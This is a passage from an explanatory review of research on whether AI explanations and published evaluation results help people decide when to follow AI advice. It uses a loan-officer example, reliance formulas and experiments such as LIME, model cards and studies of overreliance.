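# Do explanations and published evaluations help people judge when to trust AI?

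## Explanations, evaluation disclosures and calibrated trust

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes give wrong advice, so people who receive it have to decide each time whether to follow it. Developers offer two kinds of information to help. An explanation gives reasons for an output or describes how the system generally arrives at its outputs. An evaluation disclosure is any published or displayed result about how well the system performs or where it fails. Developers hope that people who see this information will follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

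A loan officer at a bank, for example, might use a classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones into categories. It labels each application "will repay" or "will default", and the officer sees the label and makes the final decision. The classifier labels one application, from a self-employed man with a two-year-old business, "will default".

### What the officer might see

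A feature attribution shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Here it could be a bar chart showing that existing debt greatly raised the predicted risk of default, the short business history also raised it, and a clean payment record lowered it. For images, developers usually draw the attribution as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture.

One well-known method for producing such bars is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work on any classifier without looking inside it. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the application with some features switched off, runs the classifier on every copy and records how the output moves. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results, and the copies closest to the real application count most in the fit. The weights are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks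 for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the application $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ in that neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by capping the number of features. The weights hold only near this one application. Debt might hardly matter for the next applicant.

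A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if this man had 4,000 less debt, the model would have classified him as "will repay". An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as three earlier applicants with comparable accounts, two of whom defaulted. A rationale is an explanation in ordinary language, usually written by a language model to support its own answer. "Irregular income and high debt for such a young business" reads like a note from a colleague, but the irregular income may not have affected the answer.

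Evaluation disclosures also come in several forms. Stated accuracy is the figure users get before or during use, such as "right on 80% of applications", and it can differ from the accuracy the officer observes in her own cases. Per-case confidence is a number attached to a single output, such as "62% likely to default". It is accurate only if about 62 of every 100 applicants who receive that number default. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their test scores or by users' votes. The bank might look at both when it chooses a supplier. A model card is a developer's report on a model's intended use, test results and limitations, and a system card is the equivalent for a whole product. The card for this classifier might show a higher error rate for self-employed applicants.

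Most of these disclosures describe performance over many cases. The officer learns from a stated accuracy of 80% that one label in five is wrong, but does not learn which labels are wrong.

### Trust and reliance

The terms for judging what she does next come from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories that predates today's AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that people could have used. Misuse can lead to missed failures and biased decisions. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without thinking about the people left to supervise it.

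*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could suffer a loss. Reliance is a behaviour, namely what the person does with the advice.

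How much people trust a system can easily differ from how much they rely on it. The officer may trust the classifier but override it because her manager wants more lending this quarter, or distrust it but follow it because she has forty files to clear by five. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot establish whether people rely on a system well, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) complain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Their search of the literature since 2018 returned 729 results. After they screened out reviews, theoretical work and studies that recorded only accuracy or agreement with the AI, 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance remained, and 20 of those used novices.

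Overreliance, in the sense now standard in AI research, means following incorrect AI advice. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is, both overall and case by case. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the idea to Muir's 1987 work and links it to the absence of both misuse and disuse.

"Case by case" is the demanding part of that definition. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 of 100 applications, and the officer, who knows this, accepts 80 of its labels and reverses 20 at random. Her overall reliance matches the system's reliability, but on average she accepts only 64 of the 80 correct labels and reverses only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Her agreement rate (the share of correct AI answers that a person accepts) is 80%, and her recovery rate (the share of wrong AI answers for which the person still reaches the right answer)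 is 20%. She makes 68 right decisions, 12 fewer than if she had accepted every label. If she had reversed the 20 wrong labels instead, she would have got all 100 right. The two rates, together with the classifier's own accuracy, determine how accurate the final decisions are.

The random officer lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system, or to its capability at a particular moment. Usage figures show neither. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) stresses that calibration can't be inferred from use or acceptance alone. For example, an officer who accepts 95% of the labels may be judging them very well or may no longer be checking them.

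People can base their trust on what a system does (Lee and See call this performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Evaluation disclosures mostly supply performance information, explanations supply process information, and the "intended use" part of a model card covers purpose. Lee and See recommended showing users all three kinds of information, under the heading "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They had some evidence for this, as pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was not fully reliable divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data. But Lee and See also reported that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it came with detailed pictures, so extra information can raise trust without making it more accurate.

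### The original promise

When Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME, they argued that explanations would help people decide whether to act on a single prediction and whether to deploy a model at all, "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible". In their example, a doctor sees a prediction of flu together with the symptoms that influenced it. Sneezing and headache count for flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor then uses her medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. Her decision depends a good deal on that knowledge, since the explanation only gives her something to compare with it.

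They also thought that test scores could mislead. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94.0% accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A second version, trained on cleaned-up data, scored only 88.6% on the same test but did better than the original on a new set of websites (69.0% against 57.3%). Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier, but online workers with no expertise in machine learning mostly picked the better one after comparing explanations side by side.

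Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known experiment is smaller. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its outputs, eight of them correct, and ten students said they trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, that number fell to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is decent evidence that explanations can expose a glaring flaw, but weak evidence about calibration. The experiment included no good classifier, so any explanation that lowered trust would have looked like a success. The students also judged the model as a whole and didn't have to accept or reject individual outputs.

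DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded work on the idea in the same year. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), cited LIME as one promising direction and set the goal that end users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. A typical end user was an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* illustrated the goal with a diagram in which the user of an unexplained system asks "When can I trust you?" and the user of an explained one thinks "I know when to trust you".

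For evaluation disclosure, the equivalent proposal came from Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were responding to findings that commercial face recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Such flaws had surfaced only after release, when the people affected reported them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses it was unsuited for, the data used to test it, and results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. Users would learn from the cards what systems "can and cannot do" and what kinds of errors they make. The loan officer would see an error rate for, say, self-employed applicants under 30 instead of one figure for everybody, which is close to Lee and See's advice to show how past performance depends on the situation. The paper included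 two example cards, for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues did not test whether reading a card helps people decide better, and it was not yet known what developers would write in the cards.

### Four links between an explanation and a better decision

For the promise to come true, four things have to hold in turn:

1. The explanation is faithful: it reflects what actually produced the output.
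2. The person understands it.
3. The person can use it to tell good outputs from bad ones.
4. The person makes better decisions as a result.

Researchers can measure each link separately, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. DARPA's evaluation plan, as Gunning and Aha describe it, already had separate measures for the quality of an explanation, the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, task performance and trust.

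To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any case, so they knew the true reasons in advance. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. For a large neural network, there is no known set of true reasons to check against. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that LIME's explanations are also uncertain because it learns from sampled copies, so two runs on the same application can produce different bars. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. A plausible but unfaithful rationale is worse for the officer than a clumsy one, because it gives her a convincing reason to accept a label that the classifier reached for a different reason.

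The usual test of understanding is simulatability, or how well a person given an explanation can predict the system's output on other inputs. If the officer understands that debt matters most, she should be able to predict the system's label for the next file before she sees it. Ratings of how clear or satisfying an explanation is do not measure this ability.

Telling good outputs from bad is probably the hardest of the four, and the agreement and recovery rates are the natural measures of it. An explanation exposes an error only when it clashes with something the reader already knows. The reliance on the snow behind the wolves was easy to catch because everyone knows that snow does not make an animal a wolf. But high debt is a sensible reason to predict default whether or not the prediction is right, so the officer may understand why the classifier predicted default and still have no idea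 whether this man will default.

Whether decisions improve depends on the comparison. To isolate the effect of an explanation, experimenters compare it with AI-only support, in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation. A stricter standard is human–AI synergy, also called complementary performance, in which the person and AI together do better than either does alone. An officer who is right 70% of the time alone, and 78% of the time with a classifier that is right 80% of the time, has gained from the AI without reaching synergy. If the system proposed a credit limit instead of a yes or no, she might also recognize that the figure was wrong without knowing the right one. Decisions can also improve without explanations. Cognitive forcing, for example, is an interface design that makes people think before they accept advice, such as by having them enter their own answer first.

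Evaluation disclosures depend on the same chain as explanations, but with a different first condition. The test result must hold for the cases the person faces, whereas an explanation must be faithful. The classifier's 94.0% on newsgroup posts was measured correctly but was a poor guide to how it would do on websites. Even when the result does hold, the officer still has to understand the figure, work out what it implies for the file on her desk and act on it. Irlenbusch argues that more information is not necessarily better. If so, a bank could keep adding disclosures without helping its officers tell reliable labels from unreliable ones.

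Explanations and disclosures also have other uses. An applicant who is refused may need to know why in order to contest the decision, and Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people would use model cards to pursue remedies. Studies that score the accuracy of decisions do not measure these benefits.

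## Theory: when an explanation can improve a decision

A short formula gives the loan officer's accuracy from the classifier's accuracy $p$, her agreement rate $c$ and her recovery rate $r$. Correct labels that she accepts contribute $pc$, and wrong labels that she puts right contribute $(1-p)r$. Whenever she rejects a correct label she ends up wrong, so nothing else contributes:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,c + (1-p)\,r$$

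Suppose the bank adds explanations, and they raise her agreement rate from 0.85 to 0.93 and lower her recovery rate from 0.40 to 0.25 (these figures are invented). She is now more likely to accept both correct and incorrect labels. Whether her decisions improve depends on how often the classifier is correct.

| Classifier's accuracy | Officer without explanations | Officer with explanations |
|---|---|---|
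| 80% | 76% | 79.4% |
| 60% | 67% | 65.8% |

With the 80% classifier, she now catches five of the 20 errors in every 100 applications, down from eight. Her accuracy still rises because she also stops reversing about six correct labels. With the 60% classifier, her accuracy falls because errors are common enough that the extra ones she misses outnumber the correct labels she stops reversing. Her accuracy is unchanged when the gain on correct labels, $0.08p$, equals the loss on wrong ones, $0.15(1-p)$, which happens at $p = 0.15/0.23$, or about 0.65.

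An experimenter who measured only accuracy, and only with the 80% classifier, would conclude that the explanations worked. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn against this reading in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, since accuracy can rise solely because people accept more advice. They also cite evidence that people follow strong automation too readily and weak automation too little, so in practice $c$ and $r$ would differ between the two classifiers, and the break-even point is only a rough guide.

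Accuracy can rise even when the officer has no idea which labels are right. If she accepts a share $a$ of the labels at random, then $c = a$ and $r = 1-a$, and her accuracy is $(1-p) + a(2p-1)$. This grows with $a$ whenever the classifier is right more than half the time. With the 80% classifier, going from 80% to 90% random acceptance raises her accuracy from 68% to 74%. Schoeffer and colleagues made the same point earlier in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, where they called this adhering "blindly". The acceptance rate alone is also a poor guide to how well people choose which advice to follow. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, but their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

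When a task has more than two possible answers, $r$ also depends on how well the person can do the task alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The explanations let both of them tell perfectly when the AI is right, so $c = 1$. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, reaches only 55%.

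### Beating the AI alone

In the example with the 80% classifier, the officer does worse than the classifier would by itself, with or without explanations. To beat it she needs $pc + (1-p)r > p$, which rearranges to

$$(1-p)\,r > p\,(1-c)$$

The left side is the share of applications where she fixes an error, and the right side is the share where she changes a correct label to a wrong one. For full human–AI synergy, she must also beat her own unaided accuracy. A more accurate classifier leaves her fewer errors to fix and more correct labels to get wrong. The table shows the recovery rate she needs if she accepts 95% of the correct labels.

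| Classifier's accuracy | Recovery rate needed when $c = 0.95$ |
|---|---|
| 60% | above 7.5% |
| 80% | above 20% |
| 90% | above 45% |
| 95% | above 95% |
| 99% | impossible |

With a 95% accurate classifier, a reviewer who wrongly reverses one correct label in 20 has to catch more than 19 errors in 20 to improve on the classifier's accuracy. With a 99% accurate classifier and the same rate of wrong reversals, even catching every error would not make up for the correct labels she reverses. An explanation that clearly helps people working with a mediocre system may therefore not help them do better than an excellent system does alone.

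### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Agreement and recovery rates are calculated after the outcome is known, which can be unfair to the person who made the decision. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details and AI advice. One borrower defaults and the other repays. By the usual definition, a loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld call this standard outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should follow the AI when it can be *expected* to do better than she would, given what she knows at the time.

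Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this idea into something researchers can measure. The person first records her own answer and then sees the AI's. Cases where the two agree reveal nothing about reliance, so Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of *disagreements* in which she goes with the AI. They then compare four scores:

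- $R_\varnothing$, the baseline, is the better of the AI alone and the person alone.
- $R$, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the two answers case by case, using all the information available.
- $R^m$ is the best score anyone could get while siding with the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- $B$ is the real person's score.

The person's shortfall, $R - B$, splits into two parts, each expressed as a fraction of what ideal teamwork could add:

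$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from siding with it on the wrong cases.

In a hypothetical case, an officer working alone is right on 70 of 100 applications and a classifier is right on 80. They disagree on 30, of which the classifier gets 20 right and the officer ten. If a careful enough reading of the files would settle every dispute correctly, the baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 90. The officer sides with the classifier in 24 disputes, four too many, which limits her score to 86 at most. But her own answer was right in seven of those 24 disputes and wrong in three of the six where she kept it, so she scores 80. Of the ten points between baseline and benchmark, she loses four to reliance and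 six to discrimination, giving a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.6. A warning to trust the classifier a little less would therefore address the smaller of the two losses.

Guo and colleagues found a more extreme version of this when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the results, and the original researchers suspected overreliance. People did side with the AI too often, but correcting how often they did so would have improved their results very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. The reanalysis uses a deliberately generous main estimate of the benchmark, which inflates this discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. If they are right,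 explanations that raise or lower trust in general would help little on such a task, because people need help telling when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

### What an explanation can add

It is not obvious where that help could come from. A program computes a feature attribution from the application and the classifier's output, and the officer already has both in front of her. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner. If $X$ stands for the details of the case, $\hat{Y}$ for the AI's output and $Z$ for an explanation computed from those two, then

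$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z} = R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

where $R$ is the best score that a perfectly rational person could expect with the information listed. The proof rests on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, by which a signal that someone can derive from another signal is never more useful than the original. The same reasoning disposes of the output itself. If the officer can see everything the classifier used, an ideal version of her would not need the classifier.

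The ideal reasoner, however, knows exactly how often applicants with each combination of details default, which nobody at the bank knows. An explanation can therefore help only by making information in the file easier to use, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two ways this could happen. Some people read the details imperfectly, and a chart that highlights debt could save them some of the work. Others form sensible beliefs but choose badly under time pressure. They can compare the highlighted features with their own idea of what matters to estimate how likely the output is to be right. In both cases, the person has to know something about lending already. A complete novice could benefit only from direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the label is correct.

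The proof does not cover explanations that draw on information the person can't see, such as a credit record available only to the classifier. A real loan officer could also learn something about defaults from a list of similar past borrowers and their outcomes, even though the list would tell the ideal reasoner nothing new.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also suggest estimating, before running a study, how much an explanation could add to what people already take into account. Their estimates for two earlier experiments fit the results. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, and heatmaps over the text raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. When people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, explanations added almost nothing to the information already reflected in their own answers, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

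One response is to design explanations around what the person lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) modifies SHAP, a popular method that divides an output among the input features according to their average contribution. The modified version highlights the features through which the AI's output adds to people's own judgments. The researchers asked 421 online participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI. Two of the six features had meaningless names ("Feature X" and "Feature Y"), so the AI could use them and people mostly couldn't. Seeing the AI's estimate with no explanation reduced the average error by 5.96 percentage points, and ordinary SHAP did no better (5.88). Adding the new highlights brought the reduction to 6.94 points. The highlights therefore added about one point in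 a task designed to show a benefit, and the researchers acknowledge this by calling the work a proof of concept. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the approach by fine-tuning language models to point out signals in a text that the decision-maker has not yet used.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI answers that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The same asymmetry exists in NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponential time but checking a proposed one is quick.

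Whether an explanation helps depends largely on the exact question. A route that crosses a wall shows that the AI's reasoning was bad, but a legal route might still exist. One drawn route hardly helps a person judge which of three exits is nearest, because they would still have to find routes to the other two. Fok and Weld expect that routes to all three would help. The same format can also work in one task and fail in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles where Einstein was born, but highlighted words of praise don't settle whether a film review is positive, since the reviewer may go on to pan the film.

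Most explanations in the research literature resemble the film review, and Fok and Weld see two reasons why they rarely expose errors. The AI may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, so nothing looks wrong. Or it may give a bad reason for a right answer, which tempts the person to reject the answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem herself and saves no time. On this view, faithfulness matters little, at least for a single decision, because the reader can check a proof even if the AI made it up afterwards.

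Lending is close to the worst case for using explanations to improve decisions. No one can verify from a highlighted feature that a borrower will default in two years, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the human–AI team beat both the person and the AI working alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not beat both. The remaining three were unclear because teams succeeded equally well without explanations. However, Fok and Weld proposed the theory to explain results that were already published, and they decided themselves which explanations allowed verification. The pattern is therefore better evidence that the theory is reasonable than that it would predict the results of new studies.

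Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim that verifiability is required. They argue that an explanation can be useful without revealing anything about the right answer if it prompts people to make better use of what they know. For example, a sign that the classifier is unreliable for applicants like this one would not help the officer verify the label, but it would give her a good reason to rely on her own reading of the file. Fok and Weld's rule therefore seems too strict as a general law, though it still explains well why a bar chart of feature weights so often fails to help.

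An explanation that makes checking possible helps only people who check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice, whereas other researchers had mostly blamed fixed cognitive biases when people didn't check. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or simply accept it. They weigh, often unconsciously, the effort and time each option takes against how much they value a right answer.

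The idea can be written as an inequality, though Vasconcelos and colleagues do not do so. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would find and fix the mistake, $V$ the value of fixing it and $k$ the cost of the check. Checking pays when

$$q\,d\,V > k$$

If the officer values a corrected mistake as highly as 30 minutes of her time, and her checks always succeed, a check is worth up to six minutes with a classifier that is 80% accurate and up to a minute and a half with one that is 95% accurate. But to do better than the AI alone, she needs a higher recovery rate with the more accurate classifier, where she has less reason to check.

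Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted from their account that explanations would reduce overreliance more when the task is hard, because they then save more effort, when the explanation is easier to understand, and when right answers earn higher pay. They also predicted that people would value explanations more in harder tasks, and would value simpler explanations more. The account also offers a reason why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one, reading the AI's explanation of a comprehension question took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, guessing and adding up the calories of the ingredients that the AI listed was about as hard as guessing the calories of the whole meal from its photo. People had nothing to gain from the explanation, so many just accepted the answer. The team's own experiments with mazes largely supported the predictions,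 but few real tasks come with an explanation as easy to check as a line through a maze. Helena Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that researchers may need to build more methods that make checking much easier than doing the work by hand.

### Sign of competence or guide to weak spots

Sceptics think most people take an explanation as a general sign of competence, so they accept more of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the formula, $c$ rises and $r$ falls, as in the invented example at the start. If the AI is much better than the person, accepting more advice brings the person's accuracy closer to the AI's, and the experiment looks like a success. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that when researchers chose tasks where people and AI were about equally good, explanations stopped helping. On questions the AI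 got wrong, people did worse than they would have without AI.

The hotel-review study offers some evidence for the sceptics. Accuracy rose by 10 points (uncertainty range 7 to 13) among participants who saw real heatmaps, and by 7 points (3 to 10) among those whose heatmaps highlighted words at random, so the ranges overlap. The AI was far better than people at this task, so anything that made them defer to it would have helped. Much of the benefit seems to have had nothing to do with what the heatmaps showed.

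Some critics would stop trying to explain opaque models to users altogether. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify it on that basis. They call this verification, but it tests the system as a whole, while Fok and Weld mean checking the individual answer the officer has received. Certification could give her a well-founded value for $p$, with the same limits as any other overall accuracy figure.

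The best reply to the sceptics is that people can use explanations to learn where a system is weak, even if no single explanation lets them verify an answer. Fok and Weld, who limit their argument to isolated decisions, accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can do over time. They compare this to photography, where automatic exposure usually works but errs on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there.

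The officer might notice over several months that the classifier puts great weight on a short business history. She knows that new franchise owners in her town usually repay, because the parent company supports them. Suppose the classifier is right on 80 of 100 applications, and that it labels ten new franchisees "will default", eight of them wrongly. If she reverses those ten labels and accepts the rest, she corrects eight errors and introduces two, which raises accuracy to 86% without her verifying any individual case.

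This works only if the errors follow a pattern and the explanations are faithful enough to reveal it. She also needs local knowledge, and probably some feedback on how the loans turned out. She could have learned the same rule on her first day from a model card that listed the error rate for new franchisees. Experimenters can distinguish this kind of learning from the effect of an explanation that merely signals competence by checking which answers people change their minds about. If the explanation only signals competence, people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Someone who has learned a weak spot rejects more answers of one particular kind, and should keep doing so after the explanations are gone.

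## Experiments with explanations of classifier predictions

In most experiments on explanations, researchers recruit people online and randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group does the task alone, one sees the AI's answer, and one sees the AI's answer plus an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can score every decision. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the AI's answer, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding an explanation. Because assignment is random, any other differences between the groups should be due to chance, and these tend to shrink as the samples grow.

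### What explanations add to the AI's answer

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used the simplest version of this design. Three hundred workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online jobs, each judged 50 descriptions of real people. Half used census records to decide whether each person had a high income, and half used criminal defendants' records to decide whether each defendant had reoffended within two years. Guessing would have been right half the time. Each explanation was a short rule listing details that were enough to determine the AI's answer, whatever else was in the record. For a defendant, the rule might combine his age and a high number of earlier offences.

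On the income task, people did better with the AI's advice than alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their results further (p = 0.28, so a gap this large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if explanations had no effect). On the reoffending task, the AI was right about 69% of the time and people working alone were right 64% of the time, and neither the advice nor the explanations made a significant difference. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of which answers to doubt, but explanations did not make them better at this. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help scored higher than the AI, and four of those 14 saw explanations.

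On the income task, people with explanations clearly did better than people with no AI. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a group that saw the AI's predictions but no explanations, researchers would have credited the explanations for that improvement. Their own null result is also limited, because groups of 50 are enough to detect medium-sized effects but can easily miss small ones. This is one reason to pool many such studies.

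The AI in that experiment was also better at the task than nearly all the participants, which left them little to contribute. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same imbalance in earlier studies that had reported gains from explanations. In one, on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

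Bansal and colleagues picked test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. People who judged reviews got an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they could not earn it by copying the AI. The comparison group saw both the AI's answer and its confidence, which made it harder for explanations to show a benefit than if the group had seen only the answer.

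People who saw the AI's confidence but no explanation were 89% accurate on the beer reviews. This counts as human–AI synergy because the AI alone scored 84% and people alone scored 82%. People who also saw LIME's highlights in the text scored 88%. In the other two tasks, working with the AI also produced synergy, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. For the law questions, the way the explanations were written may help explain this. The researchers found no program that could write reasonable ones, so a team member condensed the explanations of the right answers from a preparation book, then wrote an argument in the same tone and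 of similar length for every wrong answer. Participants who received a wrong recommendation therefore read a well-made case for it. Guo and colleagues' later reanalysis is consistent with this account, since it attributed nearly all the loss on these questions to people following the AI when it was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong, compared with showing its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may soon have become wary of the AI.

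The team also tried to improve the explanations. One version highlighted the evidence for both sides whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with those low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. In another version, a team member chose the highlighted phrases by hand. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw these phrases found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but their decisions were not significantly better.

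In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues proposed that explanations lead people to accept wrong answers by making the AI seem competent and letting people feel that it is responsible for the outcome. They asked 200 participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made an initial judgment and could change it after seeing the AI's recommendation. About half the participants also saw a SHAP explanation of the recommendation. The classifier was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that half of its recommendations were wrong. On average, each participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the recommendations slightly reduced accuracy.

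Participants who found the AI more transparent also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and those who did so switched to wrong answers more often. But the researchers randomised only the explanations, not trust or feelings of responsibility, and someone already inclined to trust AI may both rate it highly and follow it. In the randomised comparison, the correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The mechanism that Matschak and colleagues propose is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence that explanations caused the harm.

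### Showing people the whole model

An explanation of one answer leaves most of a model hidden. Designers can show all of a model if it is simple enough, and this seems likely to help people catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Their model estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side, so it predicted a number rather than a class.

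The model estimated an apartment's price as a weighted sum of its features. Some participants got a version that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one that used eight features. In each group, some saw the weights and others saw a black box. The researchers compared the versions on apartments for which every version gave the same estimate, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model guessed its prediction for each apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

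People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed their model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment was chosen to make the model overestimate its price. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so two bathrooms that hardly anyone would need added $700,000 to the estimate. People who saw the weights could see the cause of the error, yet they corrected the estimate less than people with the black box. The researchers found the same result with 750 new participants after scaling the prices down to typical US levels. People who saw the weights understood the model better, as measured by simulatability,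 but were worse at catching its errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which someone busy with a table of weights may not notice that the apartment is unusual. Their later experiments fit this idea. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made their corrections worse. In the fourth, about half of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made corrections worse among people who saw no warning. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and the weights no longer made a significant difference. However, the warning would also have helped people who had noticed the bathrooms but assumed that the model handled them sensibly, so overload is not the only possible explanation.

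The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model. If $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ the model's and $u_2$ the person's final estimate, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

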